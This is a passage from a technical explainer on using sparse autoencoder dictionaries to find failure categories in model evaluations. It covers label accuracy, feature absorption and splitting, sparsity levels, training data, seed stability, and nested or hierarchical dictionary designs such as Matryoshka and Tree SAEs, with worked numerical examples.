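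New prompts have no recorded outcome, so the analyst also has to run the failing model on them. If the model fails equally often whether or not the latent fires, the cause of the failures probably extends beyond the latent's current category.

### When the label is at fault

Labels like the one about Napoleon can be too narrow when the labelling model is given only the texts that activate the latent most strongly. By default, Movva and colleagues take these texts from the top tenth of the latent's positive activations. They used the top fifth for the Wikipedia articles and the top half for a dataset of congressional bills, which produced broader labels. They note that what counts as too specific depends on the analyst's needs.

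The choice of comparison texts also affects which cases a label covers. Movva and colleagues also tried contrasting the very strongest examples with random texts instead of texts on which the latent fired weakly. The resulting labels fitted about as well overall but tended to be more specific, so they covered fewer of the texts on which the latent fired. Their code uses this method by default for simplicity. Annotating all prompts with a label produced this way can remove valid cases instead of recovering missing ones.

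Movva and colleagues compared the best and worst labels for restaurant reviews and found a median F1 of 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. The better label was the better predictor for 17 of the 20 latents. For one latent, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variance, while a vaguer label about management responding to complaints explained 0.3%. An analyst who saw only the vaguer label would probably have dismissed the latent.

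The F1 score that Movva and colleagues compute for a label doesn't measure how many cases its latent misses, because all 200 texts they use come from those on which the latent fires. They use the texts with the weakest activations as negative examples. A label could therefore score perfectly even if its latent failed to fire on a quarter of the prompts that fit the label.

The limit (1 − a)/q on the difference between the separation scores of a label and its latent accounts for missing cases. To calculate a, the analyst needs the share of label-fitting texts on which the latent fires, which requires annotating texts where it doesn't fire. The latent's category and the label's category can have different failure rates only because some prompts belong to one and not the other. At most a share 1 − a of either category is mismatched, so their failure rates differ by at most 1 − a. The mismatched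 prompts can also change the failure rate outside the category, and adding the two effects gives the division by q.

In the invented example of absorption, a = 0.75 and the limit is 0.26. If the model fails on 35% of the missed prompts, the actual difference is 0.052, a fifth of the limit.

Labels can also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably leave out that condition, and the validation data will not reveal the mistake. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of their labels into text-matching rules. About half of the labels matched their latents almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Other labels describe the wrong concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects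 with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

An apparent miss may therefore mean only that the latent never represented the labelled concept. Failure records can help the analyst decide what to do with these prompts. The table compares the absorbed latent for negated instructions with a hypothetical latent for list bans whose label, "specifies a format", is too broad.

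| Prompts | Latent with missing cases | Latent with an overly broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the label, latent fires | 45 of 300 fail (15%) | 35 of 100 fail (35%) |
| Fit the label, latent silent | 35 of 100 fail (35%) | 50 of 500 fail (10%) |
| Do not fit the label | 920 of 9,600 fail (9.6%) | 915 of 9,400 fail (9.7%) |

The 100 silent prompts in the middle column fail far more often than prompts that do not fit the label, so they belong in the failure category. The 500 in the right-hand column fail at about the usual rate. Including them would reduce the category's failure rate from 35% to 14%, so the analyst should narrow that label instead.

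### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovery because a probe needs someone to specify the concept first. Sparse autoencoders do poorly on tasks that start with a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, but do well on tasks that require finding the concept, such as identifying which concepts predict clicks on a headline. The concept can be an ordinary one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher did not know in advance that it was the answer.

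Peng and colleagues also offer a reason for the poor detection results. A dictionary reconstructs its input imperfectly, so a classifier trained on its latents has less information than one trained on the original vector. They do not rule out sparse autoencoders for known concepts, and they cite newer studies with better results, especially when cost matters.

This argument supports using different tools at different stages of a failure analysis. At first, the analyst doesn't know what causes the failures and uses the latents to find a possible cause. Once the analyst has a label for it, finding the remaining cases is a detection problem, and the analyst should use a probe or a language model to decide which prompts belong in the category.

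However, discovery also depends on detection, because a latent that misses many cases may never reach the labelling step.

Movva and colleagues describe a way to see where such losses occur. They predict the outcome from the embeddings, then from all the latents, then from the 20 selected latents, and finally from the annotated labels. The largest loss came at a different step in each of their datasets:

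| Dataset | Largest loss | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | From embeddings to all latents (AUC down 0.08) | The dictionary does not capture enough of the embeddings |
| Restaurant reviews | From selected latents to labels (variance explained down by 6 percentage points) | Labels or annotations do not match the latents well |
| Congressional speeches | From all latents to the selected 20 | There are more than 20 useful latents |

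In a failure analysis, a large loss at the first step would suggest that some causes of failure have no adequate latent. A large loss when selecting latents would suggest that the analyst has discarded some causes. A small loss at the labelling step is harder to interpret, because annotation may recover cases that the latents missed, and this gain could hide the loss from poor labels.

The comparison shows how much predictive information disappears, but it does not identify the missing causes. To find them, the analyst can collect the failed prompts that fit none of the labels and read a random sample. Unlike the other checks, this one can reveal a cause of failure even if no latent represented it.

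## How do sparsity, training data and random seed change the categories?

Besides width, the failure categories depend on how many latents fire at once, which texts the dictionary is trained on, and the random seed used to set its starting weights. A cause of failure may therefore have a latent in one dictionary but not in another of the same width.

### Missed cases and false members

The clearest measurements of sparsity's effect come from the first-letter task. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the linear probe's. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 of Gemma 2, and about 50–100 in layers 13–25. The researchers caution against treating these values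 as optimal, because results also varied by letter.

Missing prompts and including false members affect a failure category differently. In the invented example, suppose a strict latent fires on only 200 of the 400 prompts with a negated instruction, while an inclusive latent fires on all 400 and on 400 others. Suppose also that the model fails on the missed prompts and the false members at the usual rates for their groups.

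| Latent | Precision | Recall | Failure rate | Separation score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (400 prompts) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 0.104 | 6.8 |
| Strict (200 prompts) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.102 | 4.8 |
| Inclusive (800 prompts) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 0.052 | 4.7 |

The strict and inclusive latents have the same F1 score (0.67) and almost the same z. The strict latent gives the right failure rate but fires on only half of the 80 failures. The inclusive latent fires on all 80, but it also fires on about 38 failures from prompts without a negated instruction, and it halves the separation score. An analyst therefore can't tell from the F1 score alone whether a failure rate is too high or too low.

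### When the sparsity level is wrong

Sparsity also affects what a latent's direction represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with artificial data, where they knew the average number of features per input, which they call the true L0.

In one experiment, five features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. When a dictionary started from the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, their latents gained a negative component of it instead.

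This is a form of feature hedging caused by too few latents firing, rather than too few latents overall. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. In a failure analysis, a latent for negated instructions might contain a negative component of "request for code" if such requests rarely include a negation. If the encoder followed the same pattern, the latent would fire less readily on the few code requests that do include one.

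In a larger experiment with 50 features, the true L0 was 11. An L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. The problem did not show up in the reconstruction error, because the corrupted dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary built from the true features (4.88). A dictionary that started at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 during training still had many incorrect latents, whereas one that started at 20 and moved down learned the correct features.

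Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They compute the average absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If many latents contain components of the same features, their directions overlap and c rises. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. The researchers also trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 and a small Llama model. In both, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes were most accurate near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low. They recommend using c mainly to rule out very low L0 values, because on one layer of Gemma 2 c stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0.

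An L0 of 200 is well above the best values in the first-letter study, but the studies measured different things. The first-letter study scored a single latent per letter. The later study used more than 100 classification tasks, and in at least one experiment its probes combined 16 latents, so they could still score well on a concept spread over several latents. The first-letter test more closely resembles a failure category, although it covers only spelling.

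Neither range applies directly to dictionaries trained on text embeddings. The *HypotheSAEs* documentation suggests 4 or 8 latents per text for typical datasets, and more for more complex texts. Peng and colleagues used 32 to 128 in their embedding dictionaries. If an average prompt contains more than eight features that matter to its embedding, a k of 8 could cause the kind of mixing found in the artificial data. An analyst can compute c for an embedding dictionary without labels, but its value as a guide there is untested.

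### Letting texts use different numbers of latents

A TopK dictionary uses the same number of latents for a three-word question as for a page of instructions. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by applying the limit to a whole batch. With n texts in the batch, training keeps the n × k largest activations, whichever texts they come from.

Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains one long prompt and one short one. The largest activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the long prompt, and 0.6 and 0.2 for the short one. TopK keeps two from each, so it drops the 0.7 and keeps the 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which gives the long prompt three latents and the short prompt one.

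After training, the dictionary keeps every activation above a fixed threshold instead of selecting activations across a batch. The threshold is the average of the smallest activation kept in each training batch. A prompt's categories therefore do not depend on which other prompts the analyst processes with it. Stronger activations from other latents also cannot displace one that passes the threshold, as they can in TopK, which keeps only the k largest.

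But every latent has the same threshold, which may be too high for some and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this happened in a Gemma 2 dictionary with an L0 of 750, where some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, did better on their probing tasks at high L0.

With prompt embeddings, TopK limits each prompt to k categories. BatchTopK lets complex prompts exceed k, so prompt length can distort failure rates, as it does with pooled token activations. An analyst can check for this distortion by comparing prompts of similar length.

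### General or specialised training text

A dictionary learns the features that are common in its training text, so a frequent cause of failure in an evaluation may still be too rare in general text to get its own latent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

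O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical text. They used about 195,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice exam questions, totalling 50 million tokens. At the same width and sparsity, their dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than the Gemma Scope dictionaries did. The medical dictionaries also had latents for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. This suggests that a specialised dictionary would yield narrower medical failure categories, although the researchers did not study failures.

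An analyst with too little specialised text can adapt a general dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a general web corpus. They continued training a general dictionary on this text and, for comparison, continued training the same dictionary on the full web corpus. The specialised version represented a much higher share of the rare words in physics papers.

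Collecting training text by embedding similarity worked better than collecting it by keyword, especially when the researchers tested the dictionary on physics questions in a different format. Repeated training on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the new format. An evaluation whose prompts all follow one template carries the same risk, because some latents may learn the template instead of the subject.

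Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training loss that gives more weight to the inputs the dictionary reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of exp(t × loss))

When t is close to zero, the training objective is close to the ordinary average of the losses in the batch. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss. A large t reportedly improves recall of rare concepts but somewhat reduces precision.

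Their closest experiment to a failure analysis used a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from biographies but had learned to rely on gender. Starting from five biographies, they collected 8 million tokens of related text and adapted their dictionaries to it. They report that using the adapted dictionaries to remove gender information increased accuracy by 12.5% for the group with the worst results.

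For a failure analysis, the evaluation prompts could serve as the starting examples. Using only failed prompts would favour features common among failures, but it would also let the failure labels influence the dictionary. The analyst would then need to measure failure rates on prompts not used in the search.

Categories can also persist when the training text changes. Peng and colleagues trained embedding dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five text collections. Between any two dictionaries, 26–59% of the directions matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features common in both collections were more likely to match. A failure category that depends on a subject found mainly in the evaluation set is therefore less likely to reappear in a dictionary trained on general text, even if the failure is real.

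### How much text is enough?

A dictionary can achieve good reconstruction long before its individual latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or more, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference.

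To compare the latents, the researchers paired each one with a counterpart in the reference dictionary. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both led to the same counterpart and both had a similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemma 2, they found:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
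| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Below the 0.7 threshold, paired latents could represent quite different things. One latent for cancer and other medical topics was paired with one that fired on mathematical expressions and code. The table may also overstate how well the latents reproduce, because two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

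An evaluation with 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each has 1 million tokens, a fifth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tested. A token-level dictionary trained on those prompts alone might reconstruct them adequately, but the analyst would have little reason to trust its individual latents.

Embedding dictionaries are usually much smaller and can work with fewer texts. The HypotheSAEs documentation recommends a dictionary of M = 64 latents with k = 4 active per text for about 1,000 texts, M = 256 and k = 8 for 10,000, and M = 1,024 and k = 8 for 100,000. At these settings, the average latent fires on 6.3%, 3.1% and 0.8% of the texts. A failure cause found in 20 of 10,000 prompts (0.2%) would need an unusually narrow latent at any of these settings. Adding similar prompts would help, but adding general text would not if the cause were even rarer there.

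The choice of training texts involves a similar tradeoff. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. Random samples generally gave better reconstruction. The varied samples produced latents with better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but also favoured unusually large activations. The researchers did not test whether varied samples help a dictionary learn rare features.

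### Changing only the random seed

Two training runs on the same texts in the same order can produce different latents if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in the random seed and compared them using the matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. The share of latents with a match in the other run was 42% for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

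Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in the other eight. Latents that rarely fired were the least likely to recur. This is a concern for failure analysis because latents for rare causes and for fragments of a split cause seldom fire.

A latent with no match in the other run can still have an accurate label. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its closest counterpart there had a similarity of only about 0.10. An accurate label is weak evidence that another run would produce the same category.

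These results seem to conflict with Leask and colleagues' finding that 94% of latents matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose attribute the higher figures in earlier work to smaller dictionaries and ReLU with an L1 penalty. Their own ReLU dictionaries also matched each other more closely than their TopK ones did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, which determines which inputs belong to a category.

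The researchers call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of dictionary and on sparsity:

| Type | k or L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
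| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Raising k made the TopK latents less stable across seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found the same trend. Yet *Sparse but Wrong* recommends a higher L0 than most dictionaries use. These results are compatible because a latent can be both stable and wrong. A dictionary that is too sparse mixes features that are correlated in the data, and those correlations are the same in every run. Choosing the most reproducible dictionary could therefore mean choosing one with consistently mixed categories.

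With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

The unstable latents were not simply noise, since together they occupied much the same part of the activation space from one run to another. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often divide the same region along different directions. They tested this idea on artificial data in which 20 of the 100 features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane, but a latent from it reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but it may not explain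 all of them.

Dividing the same region differently could change the conclusion of a failure analysis. In the earlier example of a useful split, the model failed mainly on prompts that banned a format rather than a topic. If a second run divided the same 400 prompts by wording instead, and each wording were equally common in format bans and topic bans, the new categories might not reveal that pattern.

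| Run | Category | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bans a format | 64 of 200 | 32% |
| First | Bans a topic | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| Second | Says "do not" | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Second | Says "never" | 40 of 200 | 20% |

Both runs would reveal that negated instructions cause failures, but only the first would reveal that the problem is with formats. The second run would have no format category, even though the difference in failure rates is real.

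### Using a second run as a check

An analyst can test a category by retraining the dictionary with a new seed and no other changes. The comparison should start by looking for a latent in the second run that fires on nearly the same prompts, and checking whether the model fails on them at a similar rate. Measuring the failure rate on prompts that neither run used for selection prevents a chance result from appearing twice.

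Three new runs are enough to separate latents that almost always reappear from those that rarely do. If the runs are independent, a latent with a 5% chance of reappearing in each run has a 14% chance of appearing in at least one of the three, while a latent with a 95% chance has an 86% chance of appearing in all three. Latents between these extremes need more runs. Rerunning is usually feasible for embedding dictionaries, since training is practical even on a laptop, according to the HypotheSAEs documentation.

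If no single latent in the second run matches the original category, several together may cover the same prompts, as the two wordings do in the example. The analyst can look for latents that fire on many of the category's prompts and check whether their union recovers it. If it doesn't, annotating new prompts with the original label can still show whether the failure pattern is real.

Whether a latent recurs across seeds is more informative about it than whether it has a good label. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many latents still had automatic descriptions that scored highly, but very few recurred across seeds.

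Training with several seeds can also reveal failure causes that a single run misses. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief retraining, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. But this selection could discard a latent for a rare failure cause, because rarely firing latents are the least likely to recur. An analyst looking for rare causes could keep the whole pool and test each latent for a link to failure, correcting for the larger number of tests.

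## Can one dictionary hold both broad and narrow categories?

Training several dictionaries gives an analyst more latents to choose from, but the training objective still favors splitting and absorption in each one, so a broad category can be split or partly absorbed in all of them. A very wide dictionary may recover the broad latent alongside the narrow ones, as in the earlier test on inputs beginning with "a", but that took far more latents than 10,000 prompts could support.

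*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead. The latents in a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, have a fixed order, and the loss trains the early ones to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

### How the nested loss protects a broad latent

A prefix is a group of latents counted from the start of the order. With prefixes of 64, 256 and 1,024 latents, the loss is

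loss = ‖x − x̂₆₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₅₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₀₂₄‖²

where x̂₆₄ is the reconstruction from the first 64 latents alone, and so on. These sizes come from an example in the *HypotheSAEs* documentation, which averages the three terms instead of adding them. In the code that Bussmann and colleagues give, the sparsity limit applies once to the whole dictionary. Each prefix then uses whichever of the firing latents belong to it.

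Suppose a prompt bans lists, so it contains a parent feature (a negated instruction) and a child feature (a list ban). Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The parent latent is among the first 64 latents, and the child latent comes after the first 256. The table gives the squared error with and without absorption.

| Latents used | No absorption | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
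| First 64 | 1 | 2 |
| First 256 | 1 | 2 |
| All 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

Without absorption, the two smaller prefixes reconstruct the parent feature and miss only the child. If the child latent absorbs the parent feature, the parent latent does not fire, and the child latent that carries both features is outside these prefixes, so they reconstruct neither. An ordinary dictionary is trained only on the loss for all 1,024 latents, where absorption adds no error and frees a latent for something else. In the Matryoshka dictionary, absorption is worthwhile only if the freed latent lowers the total error by more than 2.

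The protection depends on where the two latents are in the order:

| Parent latent | Child latent | Error added by absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 257–1,024 | 2 |
| 1–64 | 65–256 | 1 |
| 65–256 | 257–1,024 | 1 |
| Same group as the child | Same group as the parent | 0 |
| 257–1,024 | 1–64 | −2 |

If the parent and child latents are in the same group, the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption. If the child comes first, absorption lowers the error, because the child latent can then represent the parent feature in the smaller prefixes. The child could come first if an embedding represents lists much more strongly than negation, since a latent for lists would then reduce the early losses more.

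Bussmann and colleagues used fixed prefixes in their main experiments. Nabeshima published code for a random version, which draws ten prefix lengths for each training batch, favours short ones and always includes the full dictionary. A boundary can then fall between any two latents, although it rarely separates close neighbours. In dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that random prefixes performed about as well as fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on some tests.

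### Does it work?

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. Parent latents in an ordinary dictionary stopped firing when their children fired, but those in a Matryoshka dictionary of the same size kept firing.

A similar difference appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a specific latent for "Sue" and an intact latent for female words.

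The main test used Gemma 2 and dictionaries with 65,536 latents. The five prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results on the first-letter task and on reconstruction were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The reduction in absorption is very large for a loss of two percentage points in variance explained. Some loss is expected because splitting and absorption let a dictionary reconstruct more with the same number of firing latents. Training also took about 50% longer.

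Matryoshka latents were also less likely to be combinations of other latents. Meta-SAEs trained on the latents' directions explained 42% of the variance for the largest Matryoshka dictionary in the comparison and 55% for a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs in SAEBench. Matryoshka dictionaries performed best on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, but often had no advantage above 200. SAEBench and the study by Bussmann and colleagues are not independent, because they share some authors and the latter took its tests and comparison dictionaries from SAEBench. But two later studies by other groups also found much less absorption in Matryoshka dictionaries than in ordinary ones.

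One SAEBench test is similar to isolating the cause of a failure. A classifier learns to identify professions from biased data in which, for example, all nurses are women. The researchers then switch off the latents most closely associated with gender, usually 20 of them, and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. The improvement should be greatest when a few latents capture gender completely. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the improvement shrank for most designs but generally grew for Matryoshka dictionaries. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off, but the Matryoshka advantage disappeared in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

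Another test uses a single latent to classify whole texts, which is closer to how a failure category works, across 35 tasks that include sentiment and product type. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka dictionaries beat BatchTopK on this test at every sparsity level. But Karvonen and colleagues report that scores differ little between designs, and that ordinary ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 scored best overall. Most of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries therefore comes from tests of first-letter features and concept removal, and there is less reason to expect them to classify whole prompts much better.

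Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka dictionaries on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the correct features are known. They found no clear difference between Matryoshka dictionaries and other designs, and at high L0 the Matryoshka ones did slightly worse. They suspect that the chess model's small activation vectors, with only 512 numbers, partly explain these results.

### Early latents can still be impure

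A small prefix is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to feature hedging. In the earlier hedging example, a dictionary with a single latent did best when the latent pointed about 17 degrees away from the parent feature, towards the child.

Now suppose this latent is the first prefix of a Matryoshka dictionary with two latents. The loss for the prefix is still lowest at a tilt of 17 degrees, but the loss for the full dictionary is lowest with no tilt, because the second latent can represent the child. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives a tilt of about 9 degrees, so the second latent reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it. The second latent also acquires a small negative component of the parent, which corrects for the tilt when both features are present.

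This calculation covers one simple case, but it is consistent with Bussmann and colleagues' results on artificial data, where the Matryoshka latents closely matched the true features but still overlapped slightly with others.

The impurity could affect labels in a failure analysis. With a tilt of 9 degrees, the parent latent fires at 0.99 when the parent occurs alone and at 1.15 when the child is also present. If the parent is "negated instruction" and the child is "list ban", the latent fires on all prompts with negated instructions, but its strongest examples are all list bans. A labelling model that is given only those examples may label the category "forbids lists".

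### What nested categories look like in a failure analysis

The main benefit of holding both is that an analyst can compare a broad category with a narrow one inside it. Suppose that, in the invented example of absorption, a Matryoshka dictionary has a parent latent that fires on all 400 negated instructions and a child latent that fires on the 100 list bans. The model fails on 35% of the list bans, 15% of the other negated instructions and 9.6% of prompts without a negated instruction.

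With the list bans included, the parent latent correlates more strongly with failure, so the analyst is more likely to select it for labelling. In a regression of failure on both latents, the parent's coefficient is 0.054 and the child's is 0.200, so a negated instruction raises the failure rate by about five percentage points and a list ban raises it by another 20. The analyst can therefore report both the general problem and its worst case.

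Nested categories also share failures. The parent category has 80 failures and the child has 35, but all 35 are among the 80. Adding the two counts would count those 35 twice and give a total of 115 instead of 80.

The early latents also use most of the sparsity budget. In one Matryoshka dictionary with 36,864 latents, Bussmann and colleagues report that 22 of the 32 latents firing on an average token came from the first sixteenth of the dictionary, and 27 came from the first quarter. If an embedding dictionary with 1,024 latents and k = 8 followed the same pattern, 10,000 prompts would produce these average category sizes:

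| Latents | Average prompts per latent |
|---|---|
| 1–64 | 859 |
| 65–256 | 65 |
| 257–1,024 | 16 |
| Any latent in an ordinary dictionary | 78 |

A category of 16 prompts with a 20% failure rate would have about three failures, and chance alone would produce one or two. The narrow categories in a Matryoshka dictionary may therefore need more prompts than those in an ordinary dictionary of the same width. These category sizes are extrapolated from tokens to whole prompts, and they come from a dictionary with five prefixes instead of three.

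The broad categories may not match a failure cause either. The first 64 latents are the ones that best reconstruct prompts in general. In this extrapolation they fire on 859 prompts on average, more than twice the number that contain a negated instruction. An early latent might represent all formatting requirements, most of which the model follows, while the latent for negated instructions falls in a later group, where it has less protection.

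Prefix sizes are another choice about granularity. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten prefixes on Gemma 2. Using three improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but the latents were harder to interpret, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions more. Giving more weight to the loss for the full dictionary improved the model's predictions but increased absorption.

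*HypotheSAEs* lets analysts train a Matryoshka dictionary by listing the prefix sizes, the last of which must equal the dictionary's width. Its documentation says that Movva and colleagues used ordinary TopK dictionaries for their published results and "haven't thoroughly tested" the Matryoshka version.

### Penalising similar latents

Other designs try to reduce splitting or absorption without ordering the latents. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes latents that have similar directions. If the parent and child features are equally strong, a child latent that has completely absorbed its parent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with it, so the penalty raises the loss for this solution.

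Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that directions are only part of the problem, because absorption also changes which inputs make a latent fire. Their penalty pairs each latent i with the latent j whose direction is most similar:

penalty = average of ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, with negative values set to zero. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch.

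Suppose a feature occurs with strength 1 on eight inputs, and two latents with the same direction each fire on a different four. Their norms add up to √4 + √4 = 4. If one latent fires on all eight inputs and the other on none, the total is √8, or about 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for a single latent. An L1 penalty would be 8 in both cases, so it would not discourage splitting the feature this way.

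Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2. Their penalty reduced splitting and absorption below the levels in BatchTopK and OrtSAE dictionaries, with no loss in reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries had even less of both but were the only ones with noticeably worse reconstruction. The penalty also reduced absorption in a TopK dictionary, the type that *HypotheSAEs* trains by default, but nobody has reported testing the penalty on text embeddings.

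The mathematical argument that the penalty discourages absorption holds only if the parent is active often or strongly enough without the child. The researchers checked 4,555 absorption pairs and found that 88.1% met the condition.

A stronger preference for single latents can also remove useful distinctions. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. In the earlier example of format bans and topic bans, the two latents would probably have similar directions because both represent negation. Merging them would hide the difference in their failure rates. A Matryoshka dictionary could keep them as narrow latents beside a broad one.

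### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka dictionary does not record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assigns each child latent a parent, and the child can fire only if its parent fires. Each level of the tree adds its own reconstruction loss, much as each Matryoshka prefix does. During training, the method periodically moves children that never fire to parents under which they could be useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also trains its top-level latents to reconstruct the input on their own, so that they carry their own meaning.

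The firing rule prevents a child from replacing its assigned parent, but it also prevents every child from firing on prompts the parent misses. If a parent for negated instructions failed to fire on some prompts that ban lists, the "list ban" category would miss them too.

Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries had similar splitting and absorption, both well below those of ordinary TopK dictionaries. The tree version reconstructed better than the other two but had more dead latents, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure.

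They also tested a method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of any method they tested, but more splitting and absorption than the TopK dictionaries. Reconstruction score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a dictionary design to find categories.

Cao and colleagues' most useful result for failure analysis may be a warning that a common way of identifying parent and child latents can link unrelated ones. Under this method, one latent counts as the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs where the other fires. A latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fired weakly on those words. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens, had no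 clear meaning, and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

They propose a second requirement. A linear probe learns to detect when the child fires, and its direction d* serves as an estimate of the child's true concept. The score is

score = min(d* · child direction, d* · parent direction)

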